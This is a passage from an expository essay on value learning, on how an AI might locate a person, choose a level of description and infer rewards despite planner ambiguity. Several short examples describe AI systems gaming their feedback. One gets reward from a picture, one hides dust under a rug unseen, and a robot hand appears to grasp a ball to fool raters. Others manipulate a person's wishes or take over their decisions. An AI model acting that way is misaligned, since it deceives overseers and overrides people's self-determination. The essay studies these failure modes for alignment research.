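| 0 | −1,000 | 1 to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ |
| 50,000 | −500 | 1 to 2⁵⁰⁰ |
| 99,000 | −10 | 1 to 1,024 |
| 100,000 | 0 | even |
| 101,000 | 10 | 1,024 to 1 |
| 102,000 | 20 | about 1,000,000 to 1 |

At one observation per second, the physical model becomes as probable as the alternative after about 28 hours. Half an hour later, the AI is almost certain that the physical model is correct. Making the penalty ten times larger delays this to the twelfth day.

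The example assumes that the physical model keeps its advantage. If the data consists only of commands and sensor readings, the human-level model may already capture everything predictable in it, in which case the physical model has no advantage and never makes up the 1,000 bits. The advantage can also shrink too quickly. If it started at 0.01 bit per observation and halved every 50,000 observations, it would total only about 721 bits, however long the log became. A lasting advantage is more likely with precise data, such as a recording of every twitch of the person's thumb, because wants and beliefs leave so much of it unexplained.

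The figure of 1,000 bits is also unrealistically low for a model of atoms. A human body contains roughly 7 × 10²⁷ atoms, and if the model needed even one bit for each, it would take about 7 × 10²⁹ observations to catch up. The commenter who defended the argument accepted that atoms would require a "ridiculously huge" amount of data, but thought other unwanted levels, such as genes, might require much less.

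The physical model also has to be one of the hypotheses the AI considers. Designers could leave it out, but an AI that can only choose among inaccurate models may draw the wrong conclusions from its data. The thread gives the example of someone who rolls a weighted die but models it as drawing numbered balls from a box without putting them back. After a run of sixes, they expect fewer sixes because they think the box is running out of them, although the run is evidence that the die favours six. The example came up in a discussion of the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, which gives conditions under which the prior stops mattering as data accumulates. The calculation above needs only a lasting advantage, not this theorem, which is about estimating quantities within a model.

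The AI could avoid this problem by using physics to predict the person and a coarser model to work out what they want, but something other than predictive success would then have to select the coarser model. Designers might try to do this by changing what counts as simple. Steiner (2019) explored this idea in *How to get value learning and reference wrong* and gave it up. You could teach an ancient Roman which animals you meant by "horse" with some gestures and broken Latin, even though a program that recognises horses might be very large. Potassium-40 isn't physically complicated, but explaining it would take much longer. Steiner wanted an AI with short codes for the concepts that people find obvious. In the calculation, such codes would change the 1,000 but not the 0.01. Steiner concluded that even a very good prior is no help if an unwanted program reliably fits the data better.

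### No single correct level

Charlie Steiner claims in *The AI is the model* that no single level of description is the true one. In this and several related essays on value learning, he draws mainly on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who used the term *intentional stance* for predicting something by treating it as having beliefs and desires. *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, an essay on Dennett's work, compares this with two other strategies: predicting from the laws of physics (the physical stance) and assuming that a thing works as its makers intended (the design stance). Someone could predict what the vacuum cleaner will do by calculating the currents in its circuits (physical), assuming that the suck button starts the motor (design), or treating it as wanting the floor clean (intentional).

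In *True Believers* (1981), Dennett contrasts two views of belief. On one view, whether a person has a certain belief is an objective fact about their insides, like whether they have a virus. On the other, it is a matter of interpretation, more like whether they have style or talent. Dennett himself holds that beliefs are objective, but that an observer can discern them only by adopting the intentional stance and seeing how well it predicts.

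This view would count even a lectern as a believer, because anyone can predict a lectern by saying that it wants to stay where it is. *Dennett and the Intentional Stance* explains that Dennett therefore counts something as a believer only if people need the intentional stance to predict it reliably and in detail. But Martians who could predict every human movement from physics wouldn't need the stance, so by this test humans would not be believers from the Martians' point of view. In a passage reproduced in *The intentional stance*, Dennett replies that the Martians would be missing "something perfectly objective", namely patterns in human behaviour that people can describe only from the intentional stance. For example, the person in the flat might press the suck button with a thumb or a knuckle, or shout to the flatmate to press it. These movements are physically very different, but all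 of them are ways to get a dirty square cleaned.

A sufficiently capable AI would be in the Martians' position. Dennett's reply means there is a pattern for it to find, but training it to predict doesn't force it to look for that pattern. The effects of genes on behaviour are also a real pattern, so the AI can't identify the human just by finding a real pattern.

Lewis (1974), in *Radical interpretation*, posed a related puzzle. An interpreter knows all the useful physical facts about a man called Karl, but nothing about his mind, and must work out what Karl believes, what he desires and what his sentences mean. Lewis proposed to do this with general principles about persons. According to *The Belief-Desire Model of Motivation*, one principle is that Karl's beliefs should ordinarily show in what he is disposed to say, and another is that his beliefs and desires should be the same whether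 the interpreter expresses them in Karl's language or in their own. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* reports that Lewis and Dennett both had to deal with a claim associated with W. V. Quine and Donald Davidson, that there is never a uniquely correct interpretation.

Lewis's interpreter has a large advantage over the AI, because it is told which physical system is Karl. If the interpreter were instead given the physical facts about the whole flat, it would first have to decide which parts of the flat the principles for persons apply to. Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, admitted that he had put the problem too individualistically, since Karl belongs to a kind. Evidence about others of his kind may help, but to use it the interpreter also has to know what kind he belongs to.

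*The artificial intentional stance* considers an AI that builds the best predictive model it can, then follows an added rule that one object in the model is a person with desires. Steiner argues that this fails because the intentional stance is "infectious". If someone wants to eat a strawberry, "eat" and "strawberry" are human-level concepts, just as the person is. At that level, a strawberry is something people can pick, buy and eat, and its biochemistry hardly matters. The AI therefore needs to model the person's whole world in terms of what they can do in it. *The AI is the model* compares this to an *umwelt*, a biologist's term for the world as a particular animal models it. A tick's umwelt is mostly things to climb on and warm-blooded mammals, which it recognises by smell and temperature.

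The choice of level affects what an AI would do for someone. A person who says they want to stay healthy probably isn't thinking about the state of each organ. With today's medicine, "stay healthy" and "keep these organs working" lead to much the same treatment. But if doctors could replace the whole body with something sturdier, the goal of staying healthy might favour the operation, while the goal of keeping these organs working would rule it out.

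Steiner doubts that any general measure of quality will select the right level. Training the AI for predictive power leads it back to its native ontology. Training it for efficiency isn't enough either, because people's psychological models have changed over history, which suggests there is more than one efficient way to understand people. He concludes that the AI needs information from humans about humans. In *Goodhart: Endgame*, he adds that it should learn how people want to be modelled, and that designers shouldn't try to derive the model from principles that ignore humans. His argument directly challenges proposals that take only an agent as given. However, the AI can't learn how people want to be modelled until it has found the people, and Steiner's alternative doesn't avoid this problem.

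Wentworth, in *Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, is more optimistic. He suggests that for most things, only a small summary of their details matters far away, so many kinds of mind will arrive at roughly the same concepts. *Abstractions are not Natural* argues in reply that minds agree almost entirely because they are built alike. Even if Wentworth is right, an AI would presumably arrive at "cell", "gene" and "household" as well as "person", and would still have to choose among them. Current science also can't work out what much simpler organisms want from their physics. In *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), an episode of the podcast AXRP, Wentworth said that biologists talk about the goals and world models of *E. coli* but can't derive them from the bacterium's low-level dynamics.

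### What the wants are about

An AI that has found the right body must still work out what that person's wants are about. In *Machines learning values*, Petersen (2020) asks how a system's physical or computational structure could determine the content of its values. He is mainly interested in machines, but the same question applies to people.

He uses a well-known example from philosophy. A small dark patch moves across a frog's field of vision, and the frog snaps out its tongue and swallows a metal ball. Was the thought that made it snap about a fly, an insect, food, reproductive success, a small dark moving thing, or a spot on the frog's own retina? The frog made a mistake if the thought was about a fly, but not if it was about a small dark moving thing. These candidates lie along one chain of causes, from evolution to the eye. Some of Wentworth's answers lie along a similar chain, since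 a person may eat because food tastes good, because they need it, and because ancestors who ate left more descendants.

Petersen shares Dennett's doubt that there is a definite answer for the frog, but thinks that more sophisticated creatures leave less room for interpretation. If the frog snapped only when it also sensed warmth, "dark moving spot" would no longer explain its behaviour. Smell, hearing and a memory for past catches would rule out more interpretations. A frog that moved to a better pond after too many metal balls would quite plausibly be looking for flies. Petersen also cites the philosopher Fred Dretske on learning. If the frog had a fixed set of cues, one could always say that it was responding to "this cue or that cue" and not to flies, but that description fails if the frog keeps learning new cues.

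Petersen wants to use the same effect in designing machines. A machine rewarded only for seeing piles of paperclips can get its reward from a picture, just as AIXI could with diamonds. If the reward also requires feeling wire going in and hearing the clips land on the pile, it is more plausible to say that the machine's goal is to make paperclips.

People have many senses and learn constantly, so their behaviour should rule out far more interpretations than a frog's, but some would remain. Petersen quotes Dennett's view that in rich enough systems a unique interpretation is "practically (but never in principle) dictated". That is enough for everyday dealings between people. It may not be enough for an AI that can remake someone's surroundings, because the AI could create situations in which the remaining interpretations disagree, for example by making a food that satisfies every sense but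 provides no nourishment.

### Where a person begins and ends

The AI also needs to know where the person stops and the rest of the world begins. Wentworth works through a simpler case in *Pointing to a Flower*. Given a simulation of every molecule in a garden and a boundary drawn around one flower at the start, he wants a program that keeps track of that flower. Following the original molecules doesn't work, because the flower replaces most of them. Watching the same region of space fails if the flower moves, and looking for something similar fails if the flower wilts or has a lookalike next to it.

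His solution is based on how much information about the inside of a boundary helps predict what is far outside it. Noise in the surroundings wipes out most details of the flower's insides, so a short summary, such as its shape and colour, contains everything about the flower that matters far away. If the flower moves out of the boundary, a summary of what used to be inside has to include the arrangement of the flower's cells, because yesterday's arrangement helps predict today's, which is now outside. Wentworth therefore looks for a boundary that makes the summary shorter than similar boundaries do. He hadn't fully formalised the idea, and suggested trying it on a wave first. A commenter asked how the program would know that the user meant the flower and not a petal, which is also an object. The reply was that the boundary drawn at the start determines which object is meant.

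The same method might track a person through haircuts, growth and the replacement of their cells, but it helps less with some cases that matter for value learning. For example, the person in the flat might rely on a notebook to remember the cleaning rota. If their boundary is their skin, the notebook is part of the environment and an AI that rewrites it is only rearranging the flat, but if the notebook is part of the person, rewriting it is more like tampering with their memory. The notebook's contents are closely correlated with the person's plans, which is a reason to draw one boundary around both. But the memories of a flatmate who has heard the plans are also closely correlated with them, and few people would count the flatmate as part of the person.

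Another problem is that people change over time. Petersen discusses Scrooge, the miser in Dickens's *A Christmas Carol*, who ends the story spreading good cheer. One could say that his final goal changed, or that he always wanted to be happy and changed his mind about how. An AI that met him on Christmas Eve would hoard his money under the first reading, but might advise him to give some away under the second. Wentworth's boundary would identify Scrooge's body throughout the night, but it wouldn't determine which version of him the AI should serve.

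The AI can also deliberately shape a person's later self. *Can few-shot learning teach AI right from wrong?*, another of Steiner's essays, mentions a series of flashing lights that makes a person press the button for "good example". The person still has the same body, so the button press counts under a rule that identifies people by their bodies. Designers could tell the AI to ignore every wish it has influenced, but a useful assistant constantly influences people's wishes by giving them information, so there would soon be few wishes left to learn from.

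The flower method fails when a person is copied exactly, because it tells lookalikes apart by their internal details and an exact copy has the same details. If the boundary leaves out the copy, the summary of the original has to include everything they share, so the shortest summary may come from a boundary around both. But the two immediately begin to have different experiences, and may soon want different things. An AI that can run simulated users could face this problem even if no one ever builds a machine that copies people.

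### What pointing at examples settles

Designers might point at examples instead of writing a definition. In Steiner's essay on few-shot learning, the AI first builds a model of the world from unlabelled observations. People then show it a few labelled examples of good behaviour, and it learns to classify histories in its model as good or bad. Designers could use the same method to teach the AI what "the person" refers to, by marking the person in a set of recordings.

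Pointing at the person would help a lot, because it would distinguish them from the squirrel and give a tracking program somewhere to start. Varied examples could show that the colour of the person's coat doesn't matter. The designers could also mark the notebook as part of the person and the flatmate as somebody else.

Many concepts would fit the same recordings of people, and these concepts could classify new cases differently. The recordings might be most alike at a level of description that no human had considered. Since every example is a recording, the AI might even learn to identify recordings instead of the people in them.

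One of these problems gets worse as the AI gets better at learning. The best explanation of the examples is that people chose them, so a very capable AI may learn the concept "whatever people would choose as an example". This differs from the intended concept wherever people can make mistakes. If people were teaching the AI about strawberries, a plastic strawberry realistic enough to fool them would count as a strawberry.

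Steiner hoped to solve this with something like an assistance game, in which the AI treats each example as a move by another player who is trying to point at something. If the other player shows it only real strawberries, that suggests plastic ones won't do. But the AI must know who the other player is. *The artificial intentional stance* points out that the entire universe determines the AI's inputs, and that an AI able to model only a chunk of it may settle on one that isn't "precisely human-shaped". The designers would have to specify that the other player is the humans, and Steiner realised that this was itself an act of reference, which is what the game was meant to teach.

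## Why behaviour does not reveal values without a human model

Suppose the AI has found the person, can translate between its ontology and theirs, knows their whole policy, and has unlimited computing power. It still faces Christiano's easy goal inference problem, which is "easy" only because it leaves out collecting data and doing large calculations.

The hard part is deciding what counts as a mistake. Say the person in the flat cleans both squares every day except Friday, when they leave the right one dirty. They may forget, they may be too tired, or they may like a little dust at the weekend. In each case, the AI predicts Fridays perfectly. If it only copies the person, it will leave the square dirty too. To do better, it has to know which parts of the person's policy are mistakes, and the policy doesn't contain that information. The AI could look up what the person would say if asked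 about Fridays, but that answer is more behaviour and may also be mistaken.

### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, state the problem mathematically. They describe a person as a reward function R and a *planner* p, which takes a reward function and returns a policy. The planner contains all the person's skill, bias and forgetfulness, so it is a human model in the sense used so far. A pair (p, R) is *compatible* with the person's policy π if p(R) = π. The AI knows π and how the world works, and has to find p and R.

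"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" proves in its first theorem that for every policy π and every reward function, some planner turns that reward function into π. One such planner returns π whatever reward function it receives. Behaviour alone therefore doesn't rule out any reward function.

In the vacuum world, the person sucks if the square is dirty and otherwise moves to the other square. Take the earlier case in which the cleaner is on the dirty right square and the left one is clean, so that sucking leads to 1.9 clean squares on average and moving leads to 1. Three pairs explain why the person sucks:

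| Planner | Reward per clean square | Value of sucking | Value of moving | What a competent AI with this reward would do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the highest value | 1 | 1.9 | 1 | Clean the floor |
| Picks the lowest value | −1 | −1.9 | −1 | Keep the floor dirty |
| Ignores the reward and follows a fixed rule | 0 | 0 | 0 | Anything |

All three pairs predict the same commands in every state, so a longer log won't separate them. Changing the flat won't separate the first two either, because a planner that minimises −R chooses the same actions as one that maximises R in every possible environment.

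This ambiguity is worse than the one Ng and Russell found, which exists even when the planner is known. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives a theorem that if people follow a standard noisy rule, their behaviour determines the reward up to a *potential*, a term that depends on the state and doesn't affect what they do. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a 2022 proof that observing people in sufficiently varied environments can make a learned reward reliable in new ones, even if some ambiguity remains. Neither result helps when the planner is unknown.

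An AI that doesn't know the reward can't rely on cautious behaviour to avoid high *regret*. Regret is the reward a policy loses compared with the best possible policy. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Everitt and colleagues, which shows that for any policy, some reward function gives it at least half of the largest regret that any policy could have. Since every reward function is compatible with the person's behaviour, the AI can't rule that one out.

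### Why simplicity doesn't help

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a simplicity prior does not favour the sensible pair of planner and reward function over a pair whose planner tries to do as badly as possible, even though such a planner seems far-fetched. They measure a pair's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

Whatever the shortest pair compatible with π is, running its planner on its reward produces π, so a few extra lines turn the pair into a program for π. A few more lines turn that program into a planner that ignores its input and returns π. Pairing this planner with a reward of zero adds almost no length, so this degenerate pair is at most slightly longer than the shortest pair. This is true even if the shortest program for π works by planning for clean squares, in which case the planner contains that calculation as a subroutine but the reward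 paired with it is still zero.

In another degenerate pair, the planner maximises the immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for doing whatever π does and 0 for anything else. Under this pair, the person wants to do exactly what they do and never makes a mistake. The reversed pair, in which the planner minimises −R, differs from the sensible pair only by two minus signs.

In the vacuum world, the sensible pair is about as short as the others, because the person cleans competently. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the sensible pair is longer for real people, since it must record which choices are mistakes and how large each one is. In one experiment they cite, people changed how much they would pay for goods after thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers. A planner must include this *anchoring bias* and specify how strong it is and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate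 than for wine.

These judgements also depend on who makes them. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another study, people disagreed about the rational choice in a gambling puzzle, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. The order of questions can even affect how people assess their own values. A sensible pair therefore contains information about both the person's policy and whoever judged the pair sensible.

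Suppose the shortest pair is a million bits long, a degenerate pair adds 100 bits, and the sensible pair adds 5,000 bits of such judgements. Under the simplicity prior used earlier, the odds are 2⁴⁹⁰⁰ to 1 in favour of the degenerate pair. Both pairs predict the same behaviour, so no observation will change those odds.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the degenerate pairs are short, but they only conjecture that the sensible pair is longer. Even if the conjecture is false, the AI still can't use simplicity to choose between R and −R. The proof also assumes a programming language in which operations such as adding a minus sign are short. Someone could design a language that encodes the sensible pair as a single digit, but they would already need to know which pair that is.

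Other measures of simplicity do no better. Counting running time as well as length still leaves the indifferent planner almost as simple as the policy itself. Limiting the complexity of the planner or the reward separately fails because each degenerate pair has one trivial part. Requiring the two parts to be about equally complex would exclude the pairs above, but one could build another degenerate pair by using the indifferent planner in some states and the "wants to do what they do" reward in the rest.

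### The cost of a wrong human model

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) examines when designers can use a plausible human model with small errors and still get only small errors in the inferred reward, assuming unlimited data. If the AI assumes that people always choose optimally, any departure from that assumption removes the guarantee that the inferred reward has the right optimal policies.

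*Boltzmann rationality* does better. It generalises the earlier e^(3v) rule to e^(βQ), where Q is the action's long-run value and β measures how reliably people choose well. An AI that assumes this model will find a reward with the right optimal policies as long as the person takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. Even if the AI needs to rank all policies correctly, including bad ones, it can safely have the wrong β, but no other part of the model can safely be wrong.

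These results count two rewards as either equivalent or not. Skalse and Abate thought that if the AI assumed a discount factor close to the true one, the learned reward would presumably lead to similar policies. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, test this idea with a distance between reward functions. The distance runs from 0 to 1, and is 0 exactly when two rewards put all policies in the same order. A human model f is *ε-robust* to another model g if an AI that assumes f, but observes behaviour produced by g, always infers a reward within ε of the true one. (The definition also requires that f and g differ, that f can produce every policy g can, and that f is accurate to within ε when it is correct.)

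Their theorem about discounting concerns worlds with finitely many states and actions, in which every state is reachable and the choice of action makes a difference somewhere. Let f_γ be a human model with discount factor γ that gives a policy for every possible reward function. Suppose that, for any function Φ of the state, the policy stays the same when someone adds this potential term to the reward for moving from s to s′:

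γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

If the discount factors γ₁ and γ₂ differ, however slightly, f_γ₁ is not ε-robust to f_γ₂ for any ε below 0.5, whichever discount factor the distance uses. The optimal and Boltzmann models both satisfy the assumption about Φ. A distance of 0.5 is very large, since two rewards that far apart are nearly unrelated.

The vacuum world shows how a tiny error in the discount factor can matter so much. Suppose the person gets one point per clean square, acts optimally and has a discount factor of 0.90, while the AI assumes 0.91. The same commands are optimal under both discount factors, so the true reward still fits the log. Let Φ be 1,000 when the cleaner is on the right and 0 when it is on the left. The potential term adds 910 points for moving right, subtracts 1,000 for moving left and subtracts 90 for each step the cleaner stays on the right. With a discount factor of 0.91, the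 discounted sum of these amounts depends only on where the cleaner starts. Under the AI's assumption, the reward with this term therefore fits the log just as well as the true one.

With the person's own factor of 0.90, the amounts don't quite cancel, leaving 0.01 × 1,000, or 10 points, for every later step on the right. Two clean squares are worth only 2 points per step, so under this reward the person mostly wants the cleaner to stay on the right. Setting Φ to −1,000 gives a reward that also fits the log but mostly favours the left. With still larger magnitudes of Φ, the two rewards become almost exact opposites, so the true reward must be about 0.5 or more away from at least one of them.

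An AI that also planned with 0.91 would avoid this error, because the terms would cancel in its plans too, but the theorem covers that case as well, using other pairs of rewards. Skalse and Abate prove a similar result for errors about how actions change the world, such as assuming that suction works 80% of the time when it works 90% of the time. They also show that under any human model in which the policy varies continuously with the reward, including Boltzmann rationality, a small change in the observed policy can correspond to a very large change in the reward. This affects even an AI with a correct human model, because real data only gives an approximate policy.

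These results all describe the worst case. A reward of 910 points for moving right is an odd inference about someone cleaning a floor, and a sensible prior might rule it out. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the possible rewards could avoid some of the negative results, provided the true reward isn't excluded. The theorems show that designers can't rely on a human model being nearly right and need some further reason to trust the rewards it produces, but they don't show that inverse reinforcement learning usually fails.

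### Adding assumptions about people

People constantly judge what someone else wants and where that person has gone wrong, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about rewards and rationality that they didn't learn from observation alone. They call these *normative assumptions* and propose building a small set of them into the AI.

They illustrate one possible assumption with a poker hand. Alice has a full house, and only one unlikely pair of cards would let Bob beat her, but he is betting very confidently. She calls. She may want the money and judge from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to seduce Bob by letting him win, and judge from his confidence that he will. The two rewards are exact opposites in this hand, but the program Alice follows, if one could read it, would show which she wants. If it estimates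 her chance of winning from the cards and calls when the chance is above a half, she wants the money. If it estimates the chance from Bob's manner and calls when it is below a half, she wants Bob.

The normative assumption here is that a person's reward depends on how they reach a decision as well as on the decision itself. To use it, the AI has to know which variable stands for "chance of winning". Nobody has labelled the variables in a brain, as a programmer may have done in a poker program. Another possible assumption is that agents are competent, so that their goals are whatever they achieve unusually well. This would rule out the minimising planner, but to apply it the AI would need a definition of an agent.

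An AI can correctly infer a person's planner and reward and still cause a bad outcome. If the person plans imperfectly, an AI that maximises their reward can often achieve more of it by taking over their decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann note that their formalism has no concept of self-determination, so it can't represent what the person would lose.

De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, relies on another assumption, that people's values fit together rationally. He is concerned with outcomes where there is no behaviour to learn from. For example, he has never shown that he dislikes having a scorpion in his bedroom, because it has never happened. But anyone who knows that he values his health can predict that he would dislike it. He argues that an AI can infer values from other values in the same way, even for catastrophes that nobody has experienced.

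He defines the value of an outcome as its intrinsic value plus the difference it makes, according to the person's beliefs, to other outcomes they value. Suppose a woman called Miriam values having the flu at −100 and avoiding it at 0. She thinks that a vaccine would reduce her risk from 10 per cent to 4 per cent. If being vaccinated has no intrinsic value for her, its total value is

(0.04 × −100) − (0.10 × −100) = 6

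An AI that sees a woman get a flu vaccine can infer that she wants to avoid the flu. An AI using ordinary inverse reinforcement learning might instead conclude that she enjoys being vaccinated, and would then have no reason to help her avoid the flu in other ways.

This is a good answer to the worry that human values are too complicated to predict in new situations. It doesn't settle which planner the AI should assume, which de Font-Reaulx treats as a separate problem. If Miriam had a planner that minimised her reward, the same vaccination would show that she wanted the flu. He also leaves open what an AI should do when a value depends on a false belief, for example when someone values smoking only because they think it is harmless.

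### Learning the mistakes from data

The AI could also try to learn how people make mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann describe work in which Owain Evans and colleagues infer a person's preferences together with specific biases, such as short-sighted planning. A more flexible method starts with a planner that is close to noisily rational and adjusts it to fit someone who makes systematic errors. Armstrong and Mindermann call this method a promising first attempt. In another version, the AI learns the planner from tasks in which the reward is already known.

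Suppose researchers pay people for points in a computer game and record how they play. If the AI is told that the players want points, it can learn which mistakes they make and build a planner, a model of how people act on their values. To use this planner on the rest of their lives, it must assume that people make similar mistakes when they choose a career or look after a friend. Assuming that the planner starts out nearly rational is also normative, because it rules out a planner that minimises what people value before the AI has seen any data.

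People also learn as they go. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that several earlier methods for learning how people fall short of optimal behaviour assume a policy that never changes. Someone who has just bought the vacuum cleaner may press the wrong buttons for a week, and an AI that models them with a fixed planner might mistake this for a preference. The paper instead studies how to infer the reward of someone who is still learning, and it assumes less about how they learn than some earlier work did.

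Behaviour can leave a person's beliefs uncertain too. Someone who never looks under the rug may not mind the dust there, or may think there isn't any. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies how far an agent's behaviour determines its model of the world, not only its reward.

### Covering the true human model

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) focuses on false beliefs. It starts from an experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand and rewarded it for grasping a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but the viewers thought it was grasping it. If the AI knew they believed this, it could treat their approval as approval of grasping.

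In this theory, a person cares about a set of features, such as clean squares or noise, and gives each one a weight. Here, *ontology* means a function that takes a complete history and returns how strongly each feature is present in it. The true score of a history is the weighted sum of those strengths. A second function takes what the person sees and returns how strongly they *believe* each feature is present. Their feedback is the sum of these believed strengths, using the same weights. A *human belief model* consists of the features, the two functions and the set of weights the person might have.

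Suppose the person in the flat scores three recordings of the vacuum cleaner. In recording B, the vacuum cleaner pushes dust under the rug without the person noticing.

| Recording | Clean squares | Minutes of noise | Is there dust under the rug? | Does the person believe there is? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | No | No | 2 |
| B | 2 | 1 | Yes | No | 1 |
| C | 2 | 0 | Yes | Yes | −3 |

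An AI with the right belief model infers from A that a clean square is worth 1 point, from B that a minute of noise is worth −1, and from C that dust under the rug is worth −5. It then knows that B should score −4. Without C, any weight for the hidden dust would fit the evidence, because the person never believes there is any, and the AI might even infer that they like it.

Lang and Forré call what remains undetermined the *ambiguity*. It consists of every change in the scores of whole histories that can result from changing the weights without changing any of the person's feedback. They call a model *complete* if no such change in the scores is possible. In their example, a reviewer overlooks a security flaw in a piece of code. The AI might learn to value such flaws, but adding one example in which the reviewer notices the flaw can remove the ambiguity.

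Nobody can write down a person's belief model exactly, so Lang and Forré ask for less. Let Λ(v) be the true scores of all histories when the weights are v, and let E(v) be the feedback the person would give. An assumed model, marked with hats, *covers* the true one if for every v that the true model allows, it allows some v̂ with

Λ̂(v̂) = Λ(v) and Ê(v̂) = E(v)

If the assumed model covers the true one and is complete, then provably any weights in it that reproduce the person's feedback give the right score to every history. The designers don't need to know which features the person uses, as long as a linear function translates the assumed features into the person's, for both histories and beliefs. Such a function is a simple kind of ontology mapping.

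For example, the assumed model could give the left and right squares separate weights. It would cover a person who only counts clean squares, because both weights can be 1. But all three recordings end with both squares clean, so the AI can learn only that the weights add up to 2. It would need another recording, with just one clean square, to separate them. A richer model is more likely to cover the person, but it may need more feedback, because a covering model always has at least as much ambiguity as the true one.

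Even with covering, an AI needs a human model. Lang and Forré assume that people score what they believe happened according to what they want. A person who gave high scores to things they disliked would produce the same feedback as someone with the opposite wants, and the theory rules out the first case by assumption. This assumption is weaker than assuming that people plan well, since someone can recognise a clean floor without being good at cleaning, but behaviour doesn't establish it either.

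The AI also can't tell from the feedback whether a model covers the true one. Suppose the AI wrongly assumes that the person saw the dust under the rug in recording B. It can still fit all three scores exactly, with 1 point for a clean square, −5 for dust under the rug and 4 for each minute of noise. This model has no ambiguity, but an AI that relied on it would run the vacuum cleaner all night to make noise.

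## Defining an agent without mentioning humans

An AI can rule out a planner that minimises its reward by assuming that agents are competent. But it still needs an *agency criterion* (a formal test for agents that doesn't mention humans) and a way to measure competence.

The AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy has proposed a measure that helps with both, and with working out what each agent wants. It is part of a research programme she describes in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023). The programme aims to develop a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents, including a way to recognise them without assuming what they want.

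### Comparing an agent with a random policy

Kosoy's measure compares what a process does with what a random policy would have done in its place. It needs the process's policy π, a utility function U and a prior ξ, which here is a probability distribution over policies. Let U(π) be the average utility of the histories that follow if the process uses π. For a random policy π′ from ξ, the measure is

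g(π | U) = −log₂ Pr[U(π′) ≥ U(π)]

If half of all policies would do at least as well as π, g is 1. If only one in a thousand would, g is about 10.

The same probability helps the AI to infer what the process wants. Let K(U) be the length in bits of the shortest description of U. The AI gives each utility function the weight

2^(−K(U)) / Pr[U(π′) ≥ U(π)]

and divides it by the sum of all the weights to get a probability. This weight equals 2^(g − K(U)), so it is high when the utility function is simple and few policies do as well by it. Without the penalty for length, a table would look like an excellent agent, because nothing is better at being arranged exactly like that table.

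For example, suppose the vacuum cleaner's remote control has only two buttons, "suck" and "switch squares", and the person can face ten situations. A policy picks one button for each situation, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 policies. Let ξ make them all equally likely. In two of the situations, both squares are already clean and the choice makes no difference. In the other eight, the person always presses the better button for getting the squares clean. Four policies do this, since either button will do in the two situations where both squares are clean.

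| Candidate goal | K | Policies that do at least as well | g | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean squares | 6 | 4 | 8 | 2² |
| Doing exactly what the person does | 14 | 1 | 10 | 2⁻⁴ |
| Dirty squares | 7 | 1,024 | 0 | 2⁻⁷ |
| Nothing | 1 | 1,024 | 0 | 2⁻¹ |

The description lengths are invented, though 10 of the fitted goal's 14 bits are what it takes to pick out one policy from 1,024. The other 4 are an allowance for turning that policy into a goal. The fitted goal's g is 2 bits higher than that of clean squares, because only the person's own policy satisfies it fully. But its description is 8 bits longer, so the odds are 64 to 1 in favour of clean squares. If these four were the only candidates, the AI would assign clean squares a probability of about 88 per cent.

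### What the assumption of competence does

Armstrong and Mindermann used goals like the last three in the table to show that behaviour and simplicity can't identify what a person wants. Kosoy cites their argument and disagrees with its conclusion. Her method is consistent with their theorem because it favours some planners over others, assuming that a process is more likely to have a goal if it serves that goal well.

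*Finding Goals in the World Model*, a 2022 project that builds on Kosoy's work, makes this assumption explicit. It uses 2^(−K(U)) as the prior probability of a utility function and multiplies it by a likelihood that grows exponentially with g. The resulting odds between the goals of clean squares and dirty squares are 512 to 1, although the descriptions of the two goals differ by only one bit.

The assumption can also mislead the AI. Suppose the person has the two buttons mixed up and presses the wrong one in all eight situations that matter. Every policy does at least as well as the person's at getting the squares clean, so g is 0 for the goal of clean squares and 8 for the goal of dirty squares. The AI concludes, with odds of 128 to 1, that the person wants a dirty floor.

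Smaller mistakes should do less harm. *Finding Goals in the World Model* predicts that the AI will explain irrational behaviour by a lower g rather than by adding odd exceptions to the person's goals. That depends on how many bits it takes to describe the exception. Say the person gets seven of the eight situations right but leaves a dirty square on Fridays, and all eight matter equally. Then 36 policies do at least as well at getting the squares clean, and g falls from 8 to about 4.8. A goal with an exception for Fridays keeps g at 8 but takes longer to describe. If "except on Fridays" takes 5 bits, the AI favours the view that the person made a mistake by about 3.6 to 1. If it takes 3 bits, the AI slightly favours the view that the person likes dust on Fridays.

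The balance between simplicity and competence is also a choice. If the AI multiplied g by any factor above 4 before using it, the fitted goal in the table would become more probable than clean squares. *Finding Goals in the World Model* says the right balance probably won't be one to one, and suggests finding it by experimenting on simpler agents. Designers would then have to assume that the balance that works for those agents also works for people. The project included a small implementation with short lists of policies, environments and utility functions. Kosoy has called her formula for the utility function a best guess after a short time thinking, though she is more confident that the definition of g is close to correct.

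### Choosing the prior and the language

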